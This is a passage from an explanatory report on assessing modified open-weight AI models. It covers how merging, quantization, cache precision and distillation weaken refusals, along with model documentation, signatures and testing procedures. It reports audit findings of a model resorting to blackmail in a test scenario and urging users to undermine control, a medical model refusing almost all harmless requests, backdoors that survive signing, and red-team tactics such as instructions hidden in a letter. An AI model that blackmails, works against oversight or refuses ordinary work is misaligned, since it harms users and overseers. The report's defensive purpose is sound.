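The merged model contains each developer's changes at reduced strength. If only one developer added safety training, merging may dilute that training. The effect is hard to predict because halving a change in the weights does not necessarily halve the change in behaviour.

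*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested the simplest case, where Δ₂ is zero. The researchers merged the instruction-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with the base models they came from, in proportions from 10% to 90%. Increasing the base model's share weakened a safeguard, as scores on a test of toxic text fell towards the base model's level of between 43% and 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen, so the merges did not add a capability.

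Merging can also leave safeguards intact. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports on merges of all ten possible pairs of five specialised models, at two sizes of Llama 2. The merged models complied with practically none of the plainly worded harmful requests, but they inherited weaknesses from the shared base model that a deliberate attacker could exploit. A vendor that tested only plain requests would have missed these weaknesses.

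Some developers use merging to repair safety. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that reverse the damage from fine-tuning, but recommends testing merged models for new weaknesses. Seth and colleagues both repaired and damaged their clinical model by merging. Their best repair, which merged weights selectively layer by layer, raised the HarmBench refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0% without lowering medical accuracy. In another run, they took the difference between a safety-trained model and its base and added it to the clinical model at full strength. The refusal rate dropped to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%, which is worse than guessing on four-option questions. Adding the same kind of difference at a fifth of the strength raised the refusal rate to 72.0%. Neither the clinical model nor the safety-trained one behaved this way on its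 own, so the full-strength failure came from combining them.

### Quantization and serving settings

A model may refuse or comply with a request depending on whether "I can't" or "Sure" is the more likely opening. If their probabilities are close, the small rounding errors of quantization could reverse the order. Most other text would still read well, so a test of general quality might not detect the change.

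In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) checked whether quantized models that keep their quality also keep their refusal rates. The study compared 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate fell by at least 12 points. The worst case was a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points while its refusal rate fell by 68 points.

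The quantization method mattered as much as the number of bits. Seven of the nine cases were among the 11 models that Kadadekar quantized with GPTQ or AWQ, two popular 4-bit methods. The refusal rate moved by less than three points in Q4_K_M, another common 4-bit format, and in formats with five or more bits. However, one of the six Q4_K_M models failed Kadadekar's other checks. The clinic's vendor would need to know which method the repackager used, because "4-bit" alone is a poor guide to the risk.

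Kadadekar also looked for a cause inside the models and found that neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others. But this was also true in models that kept their refusals, so the measurement cannot identify the dangerous models. The study used AI judges, and larger models may behave differently. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes earlier findings that quantization sometimes strengthens refusals, and that moderate 4-bit versions can be at least as trustworthy as the original.

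A host can change a model's behaviour without touching its weights. While a model writes, it keeps intermediate results for the earlier text in a store called the KV cache, which takes up a lot of memory. Some hosts save memory by storing these results at lower precision. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured how this affected refusals of 320 HarmBench requests:

| Model | Original cache | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
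|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.5% | 36.2% | 38.4% | 35.9% | 6.6% |

An 8-bit cache made little difference, but a 2-bit cache removed most refusals in three of these four models. The average refusal rate can also stay stable while responses to individual requests change. With a 4-bit cache, Mixtral refused 123 requests instead of 120, which looks like a slight improvement, but it complied with 19 requests it had previously refused and refused 22 it had previously answered. If one of the 19 concerned something the clinic cares about, the average would not show it.

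Another setting is the model's written instructions, which vendors often change to make a product safer. Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly to the instructions of the 17 least safe models in their study. On average, the share of responses that broke an ethical principle fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. One medical model, MedGemma 4B, also went from refusing 7.0% of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3%. The reminder had a less drastic effect on most of the other models. An assessor could not have predicted MedGemma's change from its upstream results or from a trial of the reminder on another model.

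### What a student model learns from its teacher

A distilled model learns whatever its teacher's answers contain, including mistakes and a style of refusing. If the answers include no refusals, the student may not learn to refuse at all. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models, reports that developers rarely disclose in a standard way how other models influenced theirs. The paper calls this the "hidden heritage" problem. Without that disclosure, someone who receives a distilled model cannot tell whether its safety behaviour came from its own developer or from a teacher.

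A student model can also pick up traits that nobody can see in its teacher's answers. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. They instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on those numbers, which did not mention cats. The student sometimes acquired the obsession and would answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect!" The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B, and other researchers later found it in Gemma 3 4B.

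Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed on when teacher and student shared a base model, but generally not when their bases differed. They also gave a mathematical reason. Let Δ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and those of the student, which starts from the same base. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by approximately JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each weight. A small training step towards the teacher's output moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is

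Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore cannot move the student's weights away from the teacher's, and usually moves them closer. If the two models have different bases, the same output corresponds to different changes in the weights, and the argument no longer applies.

This makes ancestry relevant to safety even when the training data looks harmless. Suppose the developer who made the clinic's model friendlier used conversations written by another model, the teacher. If both models came from the same base, the teacher could have passed on an unwanted trait that no reader would find in the conversations. If their bases were unrelated, this is much less likely, although visible errors and biases can still pass through. An assessor therefore needs to know both models' bases. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, for example,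 had a teacher with a different base, whereas the hidden German-language behaviour in Clarke and colleagues' experiment came from another copy of the same model.

How often subliminal learning matters in practice is still unclear. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a common way of training adapters. If so, developers who fine-tune all the weights would have less to worry about. The student may also pick up a somewhat different trait from the teacher's, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the effects spread between related traits. An assessor who knows of one odd trait in a teacher should therefore check the student for similar traits as well.

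### Effects along longer chains

The evidence so far mostly concerns one modification at a time. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) studied what can happen when several organisations each control one part of a system.

In their first case study, a company uses a model to score job applicants and has to tell each applicant which details affected their score. The model relies on the outputs of other companies' models, such as one that reads CVs. The company cannot afford to query those models thousands of times, so it combines its suppliers' explanations with its own using the chain rule, which multiplies the effects of successive steps. Suppose one extra year of experience raises a supplier's score by 3, and each point of that score raises the final score by 2, so the true effect is 6. If both companies overestimate their part by 10%, the combined explanation gives 3.3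 × 2.2 = 7.26, which is 21% too high.

Hopkins and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. In 50 simulated trials with small neural networks, explanations also became less accurate as chains grew longer and as each model drew on more suppliers. An applicant who followed the combined explanation would typically have had to change more to reverse a rejection than one whose explanation was based on the whole system. The researchers suggest similar caution about any information passed along a chain. Such caution seems sensible for safety results, but forwarding a test report does not in itself make it less accurate, and the proof covers only numerical explanations of this type.

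The second case study has more direct consequences for safety. The researchers trained image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds, with the background of the picture standing in for a sensitive attribute such as race. The upstream developer minimises

prediction error + α × unfairness,

where a larger α puts more weight on fairness. The downstream developer then fine-tunes the model with a fairness goal and an α of its own. Across more than 10,000 models, stronger upstream constraints left downstream developers with a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The upstream choice affected the available options more than the downstream one did.

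Downstream developers could undo the upstream fairness, but they had to give up something else to do so. A statement that an upstream model is fair therefore doesn't guarantee a fair product, and the upstream developer's choices may limit what a vendor can fix. Hopkins and colleagues stress that this is not an argument against fairness, since they expect other upstream choices to have similar effects. Their results come from small image classifiers and still need to be tested on language models.

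*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" for effects that build up as components act on each other's outputs. In its example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's classifier labels the combined text a crisis. The chatbot's language model then writes a crisis response, and the company files a formal report about someone who was having a stressful day, even though each component may have worked as its maker intended.

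Neumann and Singh argue that most audits examine either a model alone or a finished application. Auditing the model alone cannot detect the chatbot's failure. Auditing the application might, if the testers think to try ordinary complaints about work, but it would not show whether to change the database, the classifier or the model. Different organisations control these parts, and often none of them can see the whole chain. The paper is an argument with an invented example, so it does not estimate how common cascades are. But MedGemma's reaction to a safety reminder shows that even two components can interact badly, and many products have more. Agents also choose their tools as they work, so the chain that an assessor tested may differ from the one that a user gets.

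### Which results the clinic's vendor could still use

The laboratory's results differ in how well they survive the two fine-tunings, the merge, the quantization and the vendor's own additions.

| Laboratory's result for the original model | What could have changed | When the vendor could still use it |
|---|---|---|
| The model confuses two drugs with similar names | Fine-tuning may have corrected the flaw or made it worse | As a warning, until tests of the assistant show otherwise |
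| The model refuses 95% of dangerous requests | Every later step could have weakened refusals | Only as a starting point for comparison with the assistant |
| The model lacks detailed knowledge of poisons | The medical data or the search function could supply it | If neither covers the subject, and the laboratory measured knowledge rather than refusals |
| The model gives equally good advice to men and women | Fine-tuning may have introduced or amplified a bias | Only after the vendor repeats the test on the assistant |
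| The model calculates doses correctly | Quantization may have damaged its arithmetic, or the search function may return a guideline in different units | Only after tests of the complete product |

The result about poisons is the favourable result most likely to hold after modification. Rounding or averaging weights seems unlikely to give a model detailed knowledge that neither parent model had, though either can affect whether it refuses. But if the laboratory asked dangerous questions and counted refusals as lack of knowledge, the original model may have contained the answers, and the assistant may now give them.

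The vendor needs to know what was in the medical examples to rely on the table's third row, and it depends on a developer it has never dealt with for that information. It could avoid much of this uncertainty by starting from the laboratory's own 4-bit version, if one exists and the laboratory tested it. Most of the published results would then apply to the model inside the product, although the vendor would still have to test how that model works with its instructions and search function. The clinic would also lose whatever the two fine-tunings had improved.

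## Documentation, bills of materials and signatures

The clinic's vendor would have to guess far less if every developer along the chain had passed on a record of its work. Tools for keeping such records exist, but they support different claims, and a buyer can easily mistake proof of one for proof of another. The claims might concern what a model consists of, who made it, whether its files have changed since then, or whether it behaves safely.

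The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group, treats each statement about a model as somebody's claim, such as "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". Readers first decide whether they trust A, then check that the claim really comes from A. Even if it does, A may be mistaken or lying.

The table shows which claims each tool supports. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and a signature ties that code to an identity. An attested training step is a signed record that trusted hardware makes while a developer changes a model.

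| Tool | What the model consists of | Who made it | Files unchanged | Behaves safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The maker's description | The maker's statement | No | The maker's test results, if any |
| AIBOM | The author's list of components | Names of suppliers | Only if it includes hashes | No, apart from links to tests |
| Hash | No | No | Yes, if the published hash is genuine | No |
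| Signature | No | Proof of who signed | Yes, since the signing | No |
| Attested training step | Proof of which files went in | Proof of which system did the work | Yes, from one step to the next | No |

### Model cards and the Safety Card

Researchers at Google proposed model cards in 2019 to tell users what a model is for and how well it performs. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) compares a model card to a food's nutrition label and a bill of materials to its ingredient list. On Hugging Face, a model card is a page of free text with a short block of structured data at the top. Publishers can skip the sections on risks and limitations.

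Of the 500 popular open-weight models that Chae and colleagues examined in January 2026, 498 had a model card and 376 had something specific about safety. The most downloaded models were no better documented than the rest. The safety counts probably overstate what the cards contain, because the researchers searched for keywords. Their keywords for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers include every word that starts with "capabilit", so a card that only praised a model's capabilities would have been among the 256 counted as mentioning such dangers. Cards that discussed safety often contained only a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing a test or the conditions under which the model failed.

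Chae and colleagues argue that such cards are not enough for open-weight models, which other people will modify. The cards often omit a model's heritage, and they cannot set binding rules or settle who is responsible for a derived version. The researchers therefore want better use policies and licences as well as better cards. Only 106 of the 500 models had a use policy, and a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 may override that policy by granting broad rights without its restrictions.

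Their proposed Safety Card asks for:

- the model's heritage, including base models, merges and any model that influenced it through generated data, distillation or feedback, even if it contributed no weights;
- each stage of safety training, and whether people or other models gave the feedback;
- observed responses to harmful requests, including reworded requests, role play and gradual escalation over a conversation;
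- known failures, areas nobody tested, and "known unknowns" such as the biases of a closed model that wrote some of the training data;
- a notice to later developers that safety properties "do not automatically transfer" to derived models.

Under this last rule, a card applies to one release only. Anyone who fine-tunes the model has to test it again and update or replace the card. They may refer to the base model's card but not copy it word for word. Otherwise a card could report the base model's refusal rate for a version that no longer refuses most harmful requests, like one that Seth and colleagues fine-tuned.

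The template lists distillation, merging and retraining as changes that require new tests, but not quantization. Quantization can also remove refusals, though a broader rule about redistributed models would cover it. Benchmark scores are optional because Chae and colleagues consider heritage more important. An assessor can use heritage to help choose tests, but still needs the earlier results to see how much a modification has changed the model.

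### The fields of an AI bill of materials

Software companies use a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, users can check the list to see whether their software contains that component. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list to models and datasets.

The two most common formats for bills of materials are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. Both now have fields for the origin, licence and integrity of models and datasets. The current version of CycloneDX, 1.7, is also an international standard, Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* gives a sample entry for an invented text-to-speech model. The entry's "pedigree" field lists the base model under "ancestors", with its name, its version and a link to its model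 card. However, Erfan and colleagues' measurements suggest that publishers often leave such fields empty.

A format determines how to record information, but someone still has to decide what to include. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of 50 elements in seven groups, which cover the AIBOM itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security measures and performance. The elements supplement the ordinary SBOM fields, which CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and its partners updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

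Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, object that a voluntary list of "minimum elements" cannot serve as a minimum. They also find some elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. Their own shorter list starts with fields they consider achievable now, including names, versions, licences, suppliers and hashes. They expect it to be harder to document a dataset's original sources, its country of origin and how earlier holders filtered it. These harder fields are often the ones that would help assessors decide what to test.

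Even a complete AIBOM may contain no safety results. The G7 list has fields for known limitations and security metrics, but none specifically for refusals or harmful answers. An assessor would have to follow a link to the model card, which may not include those results either.

### An entry for the clinic's assistant

The vendor could fill in an AIBOM for the assistant as follows, using a selection of the G7 fields.

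| Field | What it records | Vendor's entry |
|---|---|---|
| AIBOM author and date | Who compiled the list, and when | The vendor, on the release date |
| System components | Models, databases and other software | The language model, the search function and the clinic's guidelines |
| Model name and version | Which release the product uses | The quantized file's name; version UNKNOWN, because the repackager gave none |
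| Model hash | A code that identifies the exact file | The result of the vendor's own calculation |
| Model producers | Everyone who trained or changed the model | The laboratory and four account names; real identities UNKNOWN |
| Model properties | Size and structure | Details from the configuration file |
| Lineage | Models that this one came from, including teachers | A merge of two fine-tuned versions of the laboratory's model, according to the hobbyist; proportions and teachers UNKNOWN |
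| Training properties | Methods used at each stage | The laboratory's description; the fine-tuners' methods UNKNOWN |
| Known limitations | Weaknesses that a user should expect | The laboratory's list for the original; those of the quantized merge UNKNOWN until the vendor tests it |
| Model licence | Terms of use | The repackager's label; agreement with earlier licences UNKNOWN |
| Medical data | Origin, processing and sensitivity | UNKNOWN, including whether it contains patients' records |
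| Conversational data | The same | UNKNOWN, including whether another model wrote it |
| Search data | The same | The clinic's guidelines, with their date and hash |
| Security controls | Filters, access rules and other protections | The vendor's own measures |

The vendor can fill in what it did itself and what it can calculate or read from the file. For the model's lineage, it relies on what the hobbyist reported. Most of the information it cannot fill in concerns work by developers it has had no contact with.

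Friedman and Leiserson recommend recording such gaps instead of leaving fields out. If the field were blank, the clinic could not tell whether the vendor had looked for the medical data's origin or forgotten to. An entry that also gave the reason, such as "the developer did not reply" or "the developer refused to disclose this", would help the clinic decide whether to ask again.

### Hashes and signatures

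A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single weight gives a completely different one. The function is designed to make it practically impossible to construct another file with the same hash. The vendor can therefore calculate the hash of its download and compare it with the one the publisher posted. But an attacker who can replace the file on a download page may also be able to replace the hash next to it.

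Signatures address this problem. The producer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check its signatures. The procedure that the Coalition for Secure AI recommends has five steps:

1. The producer calculates a hash of every file in the model, including the weights and configuration.
2. It lists these hashes in a document called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with its private key.
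4. The user checks the signature with the public key and decides whether to trust the signer.
5. The user recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. If any of them differs, the check fails.

Anyone who steals a long-lived private key can sign malicious models in the owner's name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a tool that reduces this risk by using a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The tool also records each signature in a log, so a company can notice if an insider signs a model without permission. NVIDIA has signed every model in its catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Google's platform Kaggle has adopted the same signing specification.

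The laboratory's signature will not match the clinic's model, because later developers changed the weights. Each of them would have to sign their own version and link it to the signed version they started from. The vendor could then follow the links back to the laboratory, provided that every developer along the way had signed.

### Attesting each training step

A chain of signatures shows who declared each modification, but a developer could sign a false account of it. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, propose using hardware to produce better evidence. The developer trains the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even its operator should not be able to tamper with. In simplified form, the record of one fine-tuning run is

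R = Sign[H(W₀), H(D), H(C), H(W₁)],

where H is the hash function, W₀ the starting weights, D the training data, C the code and settings, and W₁ the resulting weights. The environment signs the record with a key that the developer cannot use directly.

The next developer's record has to begin with H(W₁). If it begins with a different hash, a verifier knows that a step is missing or that someone has swapped the file. The developer can keep the dataset private, because the record contains only its hash. Spoczynski and colleagues tried their system while fine-tuning two language models, both small by current standards.

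Similar hardware could give a hosting company's customers evidence of which model answered their request. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing systems record only how the protected environment was set up. An attacker who exploits a software flaw could later replace the weights or send the request to a smaller model without changing the evidence.

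Chantasantitam and colleagues built a monitor that checks, while the model runs, whether anything other than the requested operation has altered the output. With the monitor, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for simple neural networks. These models are far simpler than a language model, so the slowdown for a chatbot is unclear. Zero-knowledge proofs, which rely on mathematics instead of trusted hardware, are much slower. One earlier method took at least 518 times as long as the training, even for logistic regression, a very simple statistical model.

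### A valid signature on a poisoned model

The developer of the medical model could unknowingly fine-tune it on a poisoned dataset in a trusted environment and then sign the result. The vendor would find that the signature is valid, the hashes match and the training record identifies the exact dataset, but the model would still have a backdoor. The signature shows that the weights have not changed since the developer signed them, and the backdoor was already in those weights.

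Suppose also that the vendor puts the chance of tampering at 1%, divided equally between tampering before and after signing. A valid signature practically rules out tampering after signing but provides no evidence about tampering before it. The probability of tampering therefore falls to 0.005/0.995, or about 0.5%, and further signature checks cannot reduce it.

A developer can also sign a model with an empty model card, so a valid signature does not require good documentation. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges in its guide that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, but it also claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". This does not follow, because proof that a file has not changed since its maker signed it makes it harder for the maker to blame someone else for a defect.

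Signed records become more useful once someone has discovered a problem. If the medical dataset turns out to contain poisoned data, its hash in the training records identifies the models trained on it. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends that developers enter the hashes of their datasets in a permanent log before training starts, so that nobody can alter the records later.

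### Warnings after release

Some problems come to light only after other developers have built on a model. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (Wang, Norozi Iranzad et al., 2024) describes such a case in healthcare. PLIP, a model that connects medical images with text, had used 32,000 images from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. Some of these may have been among the 32,000, because PLIP's developers had not rigorously filtered the images they used.

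Wang and colleagues found four published healthcare models that depended on PLIP. They spent at least two hours per model reading papers and documentation, and the whole investigation took over 60 hours. They propose replacing this work with a "unified model record", a machine-readable file that lists the models and datasets a model depends on. A public index would store the records, much as package indexes do for software. When someone reported a flaw, the index would use the listed dependencies to alert the owners of all dependent models. The index held just over 50 records when they published the proposal.

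A warning can get lost wherever a developer has not recorded a link. For a warning about a flaw in the medical model to reach the clinic's vendor, the index needs three links: from the medical model to the merge, from the merge to the quantized file, and from that file to the assistant. If each link independently has an 80% chance of being recorded, the warning has a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of reaching the vendor. A search by hash would find exact copies of the flawed model, even under new names, but not derived models, whose hashes differ. Fingerprints could suggest some of the missing links.

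In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) show how far flawed models can spread without such a system. They started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security company's scanner had flagged. Developers had referred to these models in 5,040 code repositories and 1,239 applications, and had fine-tuned them into 419 derived models. The warnings did not carry over to the derived models, only 43 of which had flags of their own.

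One flagged model, a text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, had 24 derived versions. Only four of them had moved to a safer file format, and the scanner had not examined most of the 24.

The flags mostly concern file formats that can run hidden code when a program loads the model, rather than harmful answers. A derived model in a safe format may not have the problem, so the 419 are not all dangerous. Some of the repositories use flagged models only for automated software tests. But Nguyen and colleagues could count only links that developers had recorded, so they consider their totals a lower bound.

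They also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models. None of the patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin. Signing will not protect developers who load models this way, because a signature helps only if someone checks it.

Programmers can run a tool that checks the ordinary software packages they use against a database of known flaws. Nguyen and colleagues call for similar machine-readable records for AI models, which would also have to cover how derived models relate to the originals.

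A warning about a flaw in a model's behaviour should probably include the prompts that reveal it. Fine-tuning may have removed the flaw from a derived model or made it worse, so the index could list that model only as possibly affected. If the laboratory discovered that its model confused two drugs, the clinic's vendor could run the laboratory's prompts on the assistant and publish the result. Prompts that reveal a backdoor would also show attackers how to use it, so the index might have to send them privately.

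### Cost, false claims and false reassurance

All this documentation takes time. Chae and colleagues discuss consumer law research that found mandatory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people and can burden small firms more than large ones. They reply that most readers of model cards are developers, who can make better use of technical information. But their template has nine sections and dozens of boxes, and a hobbyist who merged two models in an evening is unlikely to complete it.

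Software can calculate hashes, read configuration files and copy details from upstream records, but it cannot find out where a dataset came from if nobody wrote that down. Developers could record this with little effort when they collect the data, whereas reconstructing it later may be impossible. Friedman and Leiserson add that vendors will face higher costs if every customer asks for a different kind of AIBOM, so it makes sense to agree on a short list first.

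Developers may also lie or leave out bad results. Chae and colleagues concede this and suggest outside audits and checks by the platforms that distribute models. A signature makes lying riskier for an established company, because the false claim remains tied to its name. Friedman and Leiserson note that customers may also have legal remedies if the requirements are clear enough. Neither deterrent works well against an anonymous hobbyist, who can open another account.

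Even accurate records go out of date. If a record includes the model's hash, a reader can check whether it describes the file they have. A tool can also generate a new AIBOM for each release. These measures work less well for a hosted model that changes without notice, or for an agent that chooses its tools as it works. Friedman and Leiserson accept that an AIBOM cannot capture the state of such a system at a particular moment.

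False reassurance is harder to prevent. A clinic that sees the word "signed" may stop asking questions. The G7 group states that an AIBOM is not enough by itself even for cybersecurity, and the Safety Card begins with a notice that the card does not guarantee safe use, but a busy buyer may read neither. Platforms could help by replacing general labels such as "verified" with the specific claim, for example "unchanged since the repackager signed it on 3 May". This would make it clearer to the clinic that nobody had vouched for the model's advice about medicines.

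## How to assess a model whose history is incomplete

The vendor of the clinic's assistant will probably never find out what the medical examples and the conversations contained, but it still has to decide whether to sell the product, and the clinic whether to use it. The procedure below turns as many gaps as possible into questions that can be answered by testing, then limits the harm from the rest.

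| Step | Gap it narrows | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the exact version and settings | Which model the results describe | How anyone made that model |
| 2. Turn each gap into a testable hypothesis | Which conditions to test | Flaws nobody thought of |
| 3. Test the derived model beside its base | What the modifications changed | Flaws that both models share |
| 4. Attack the product in its intended use | What a determined user can make it do | Attacks the testers did not try |
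| 5. Inspect the weights | Whether certain kinds of backdoor are present | Other backdoors, and flaws nobody planted |
| 6. Limit permissions and monitor | How much harm an undetected flaw can do | Bad advice that people act on |
| 7. Retest after changes | Whether old results still apply | Changes nobody announces |
| 8. Record what remains unknown, then decide | What the buyer is accepting | The unknown facts themselves |

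### Fixing the version and the settings

The vendor calculates the hash of the weights file and keeps a copy. It also records everything else that affects the answers, such as the software that runs the model, the temperature, the precision of the cache, the written instructions and the date of the clinic's guidelines. The vendor should scan the model's files for malware before loading them, as Microsoft recommends.

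The settings a model runs with can matter as much as its weights. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 in two setups. The first was Moonshot's own service, with step-by-step reasoning on and a filter that blocks some requests. The second was another company's copy of the published weights, with reasoning off and no filter.

| Measurement | Moonshot's service | Published weights elsewhere |
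|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a test scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Score for honesty under pressure | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts to persuade users in favour of undermining control | 7% | 95% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 70% | 4% |

Agarwal changed the host, the filter and the reasoning at the same time, so the audit cannot separate their effects. Many of the refusals on Moonshot's service were blank responses from the filter. The downloaded weights do not include that filter, so a vendor that uses them but relies on tests of Moonshot's service would wrongly attribute the filter's refusals to the model.

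A simple way to check the test setup is to repeat a result that the upstream developer published. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, did this for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's scores to rule out configuration mistakes. It also found that mathematics scores dropped by 5–10% without a particular prompt that Z.ai supplies.

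A vendor that uses a hosted model has no file to hash. It can ask the host to keep one version available. It can also save the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts and run the tests that detect a change of model.

### Turning gaps into hypotheses

A gap becomes useful once the vendor rewrites it as a statement that a test could show to be false. "The conversational data may be poor" gives a tester nothing to do. The vendor could start with these:

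| Gap | Hypothesis | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Country the medical examples came from | The assistant confuses medicines whose names differ between countries | Ask about every such medicine the clinic stocks |
| Source of the conversations | It recommends home remedies more often than the laboratory's original model does | Give both models the same common complaints |
| Effect of fine-tuning and merging on refusals | It refuses fewer dangerous requests than the original | Give both models the same dangerous requests |
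| Quantization method | It makes more arithmetic errors than the unrounded merge | Give both versions the same dose calculations |
| Possible tampering | Some input makes it give dangerous advice or reveal records | Scan the weights and try unusual inputs |

The vendor should decide before testing what result would count against the product, because almost any error rate can look tolerable to someone who has already spent months on the software. Tampering is the one hypothesis that no number of tests can refute. The vendor can make it less likely or less harmful, but the final record will still contain some uncertainty about it.

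Asking a model's developer may take less work than testing the model. Charnock and colleagues list what a company could tell outside evaluators even if it wants to reveal as little as possible: the topics and sources it excluded from the training data, the subjects that fine-tuning and safety training covered, and the vulnerabilities it knows about. They wrote the list for the largest AI companies, but a hobbyist could answer the same questions in ten minutes without handing over any data.

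### Testing the derived model beside its base

Suppose the vendor writes 500 separate prompts, some of them dangerous requests and others ordinary questions to which a wrong answer could hurt someone. It gives each prompt to the laboratory's original model and to the quantized merge, using the same instructions and settings. A pharmacist who cannot see which model wrote which answer marks every answer safe or unsafe. These are invented results:

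| | Derived model safe | Derived model unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model safe | 450 | 30 | 480 |
| Base model unsafe | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 455 | 45 | 500 |

The share of unsafe answers rose from 4% to 9%. To find out whether chance could explain this, the vendor can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the prompts on which the two models differ. Thirty answers became unsafe and five became safe. If the modifications had no tendency in either direction, each of those 35 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and about 17 or 18 would go each way. The statistic is

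(30 − 5)² / (30 + 5) = 625/35 ≈ 17.9.

The test statistic of 17.9 exceeds 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce a value that high about once in 40,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in unsafe answers is 2.7 to 7.3 percentage points.

Pairing the answers makes the test more sensitive. If the vendor had treated the two sets as unrelated samples, the equivalent statistic would have been only 10.3, because differences in difficulty between prompts would have counted as noise. That result would still be significant, but in a smaller test the choice of method could determine whether the result is significant.

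The vendor can conclude that the derived model is less safe than the original on prompts like these, with these settings. Because the vendor chose the prompts for their difficulty instead of sampling them from real use, the 9% figure doesn't predict how often the assistant will give unsafe answers to the clinic's questions. The totals also don't show how bad the answers were. Thirty slightly careless replies would matter less than one that recommended a fatal dose, so someone has to read all 35 changed answers, as well as the 15 that were unsafe from both models.

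The comparison also doesn't show what caused the difference. If the hobbyist published the merged model from before quantization, the vendor could run the same prompts on it. If that version also gave about 455 safe answers, quantization probably didn't cause the difference, and the vendor could test the two fine-tuned parents next. If the hobbyist named the wrong original, the comparison would have been between two unrelated models, so it may be worth testing the model's ancestry first.

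A reassuring result would need the same caution. If ten answers had become unsafe and ten had become safe, the statistic would be zero, even though one of the newly unsafe answers might concern a drug the clinic uses daily. A backdoor would not affect the table unless one of the 500 prompts contained its trigger. The vendor should also run the base model twice to see how many answers change by chance. Such changes go both ways about equally often, so they would be unlikely to produce a split of 30 to 5.

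### Attacking the product in its intended use

The vendor then tries to make the complete product fail, with its instructions and search function in place. The testers should include a pharmacist, a nurse and someone who knows how attackers think. They reword requests after a refusal, build up to a dangerous question over several messages, and hide instructions for the model inside a patient's letter.

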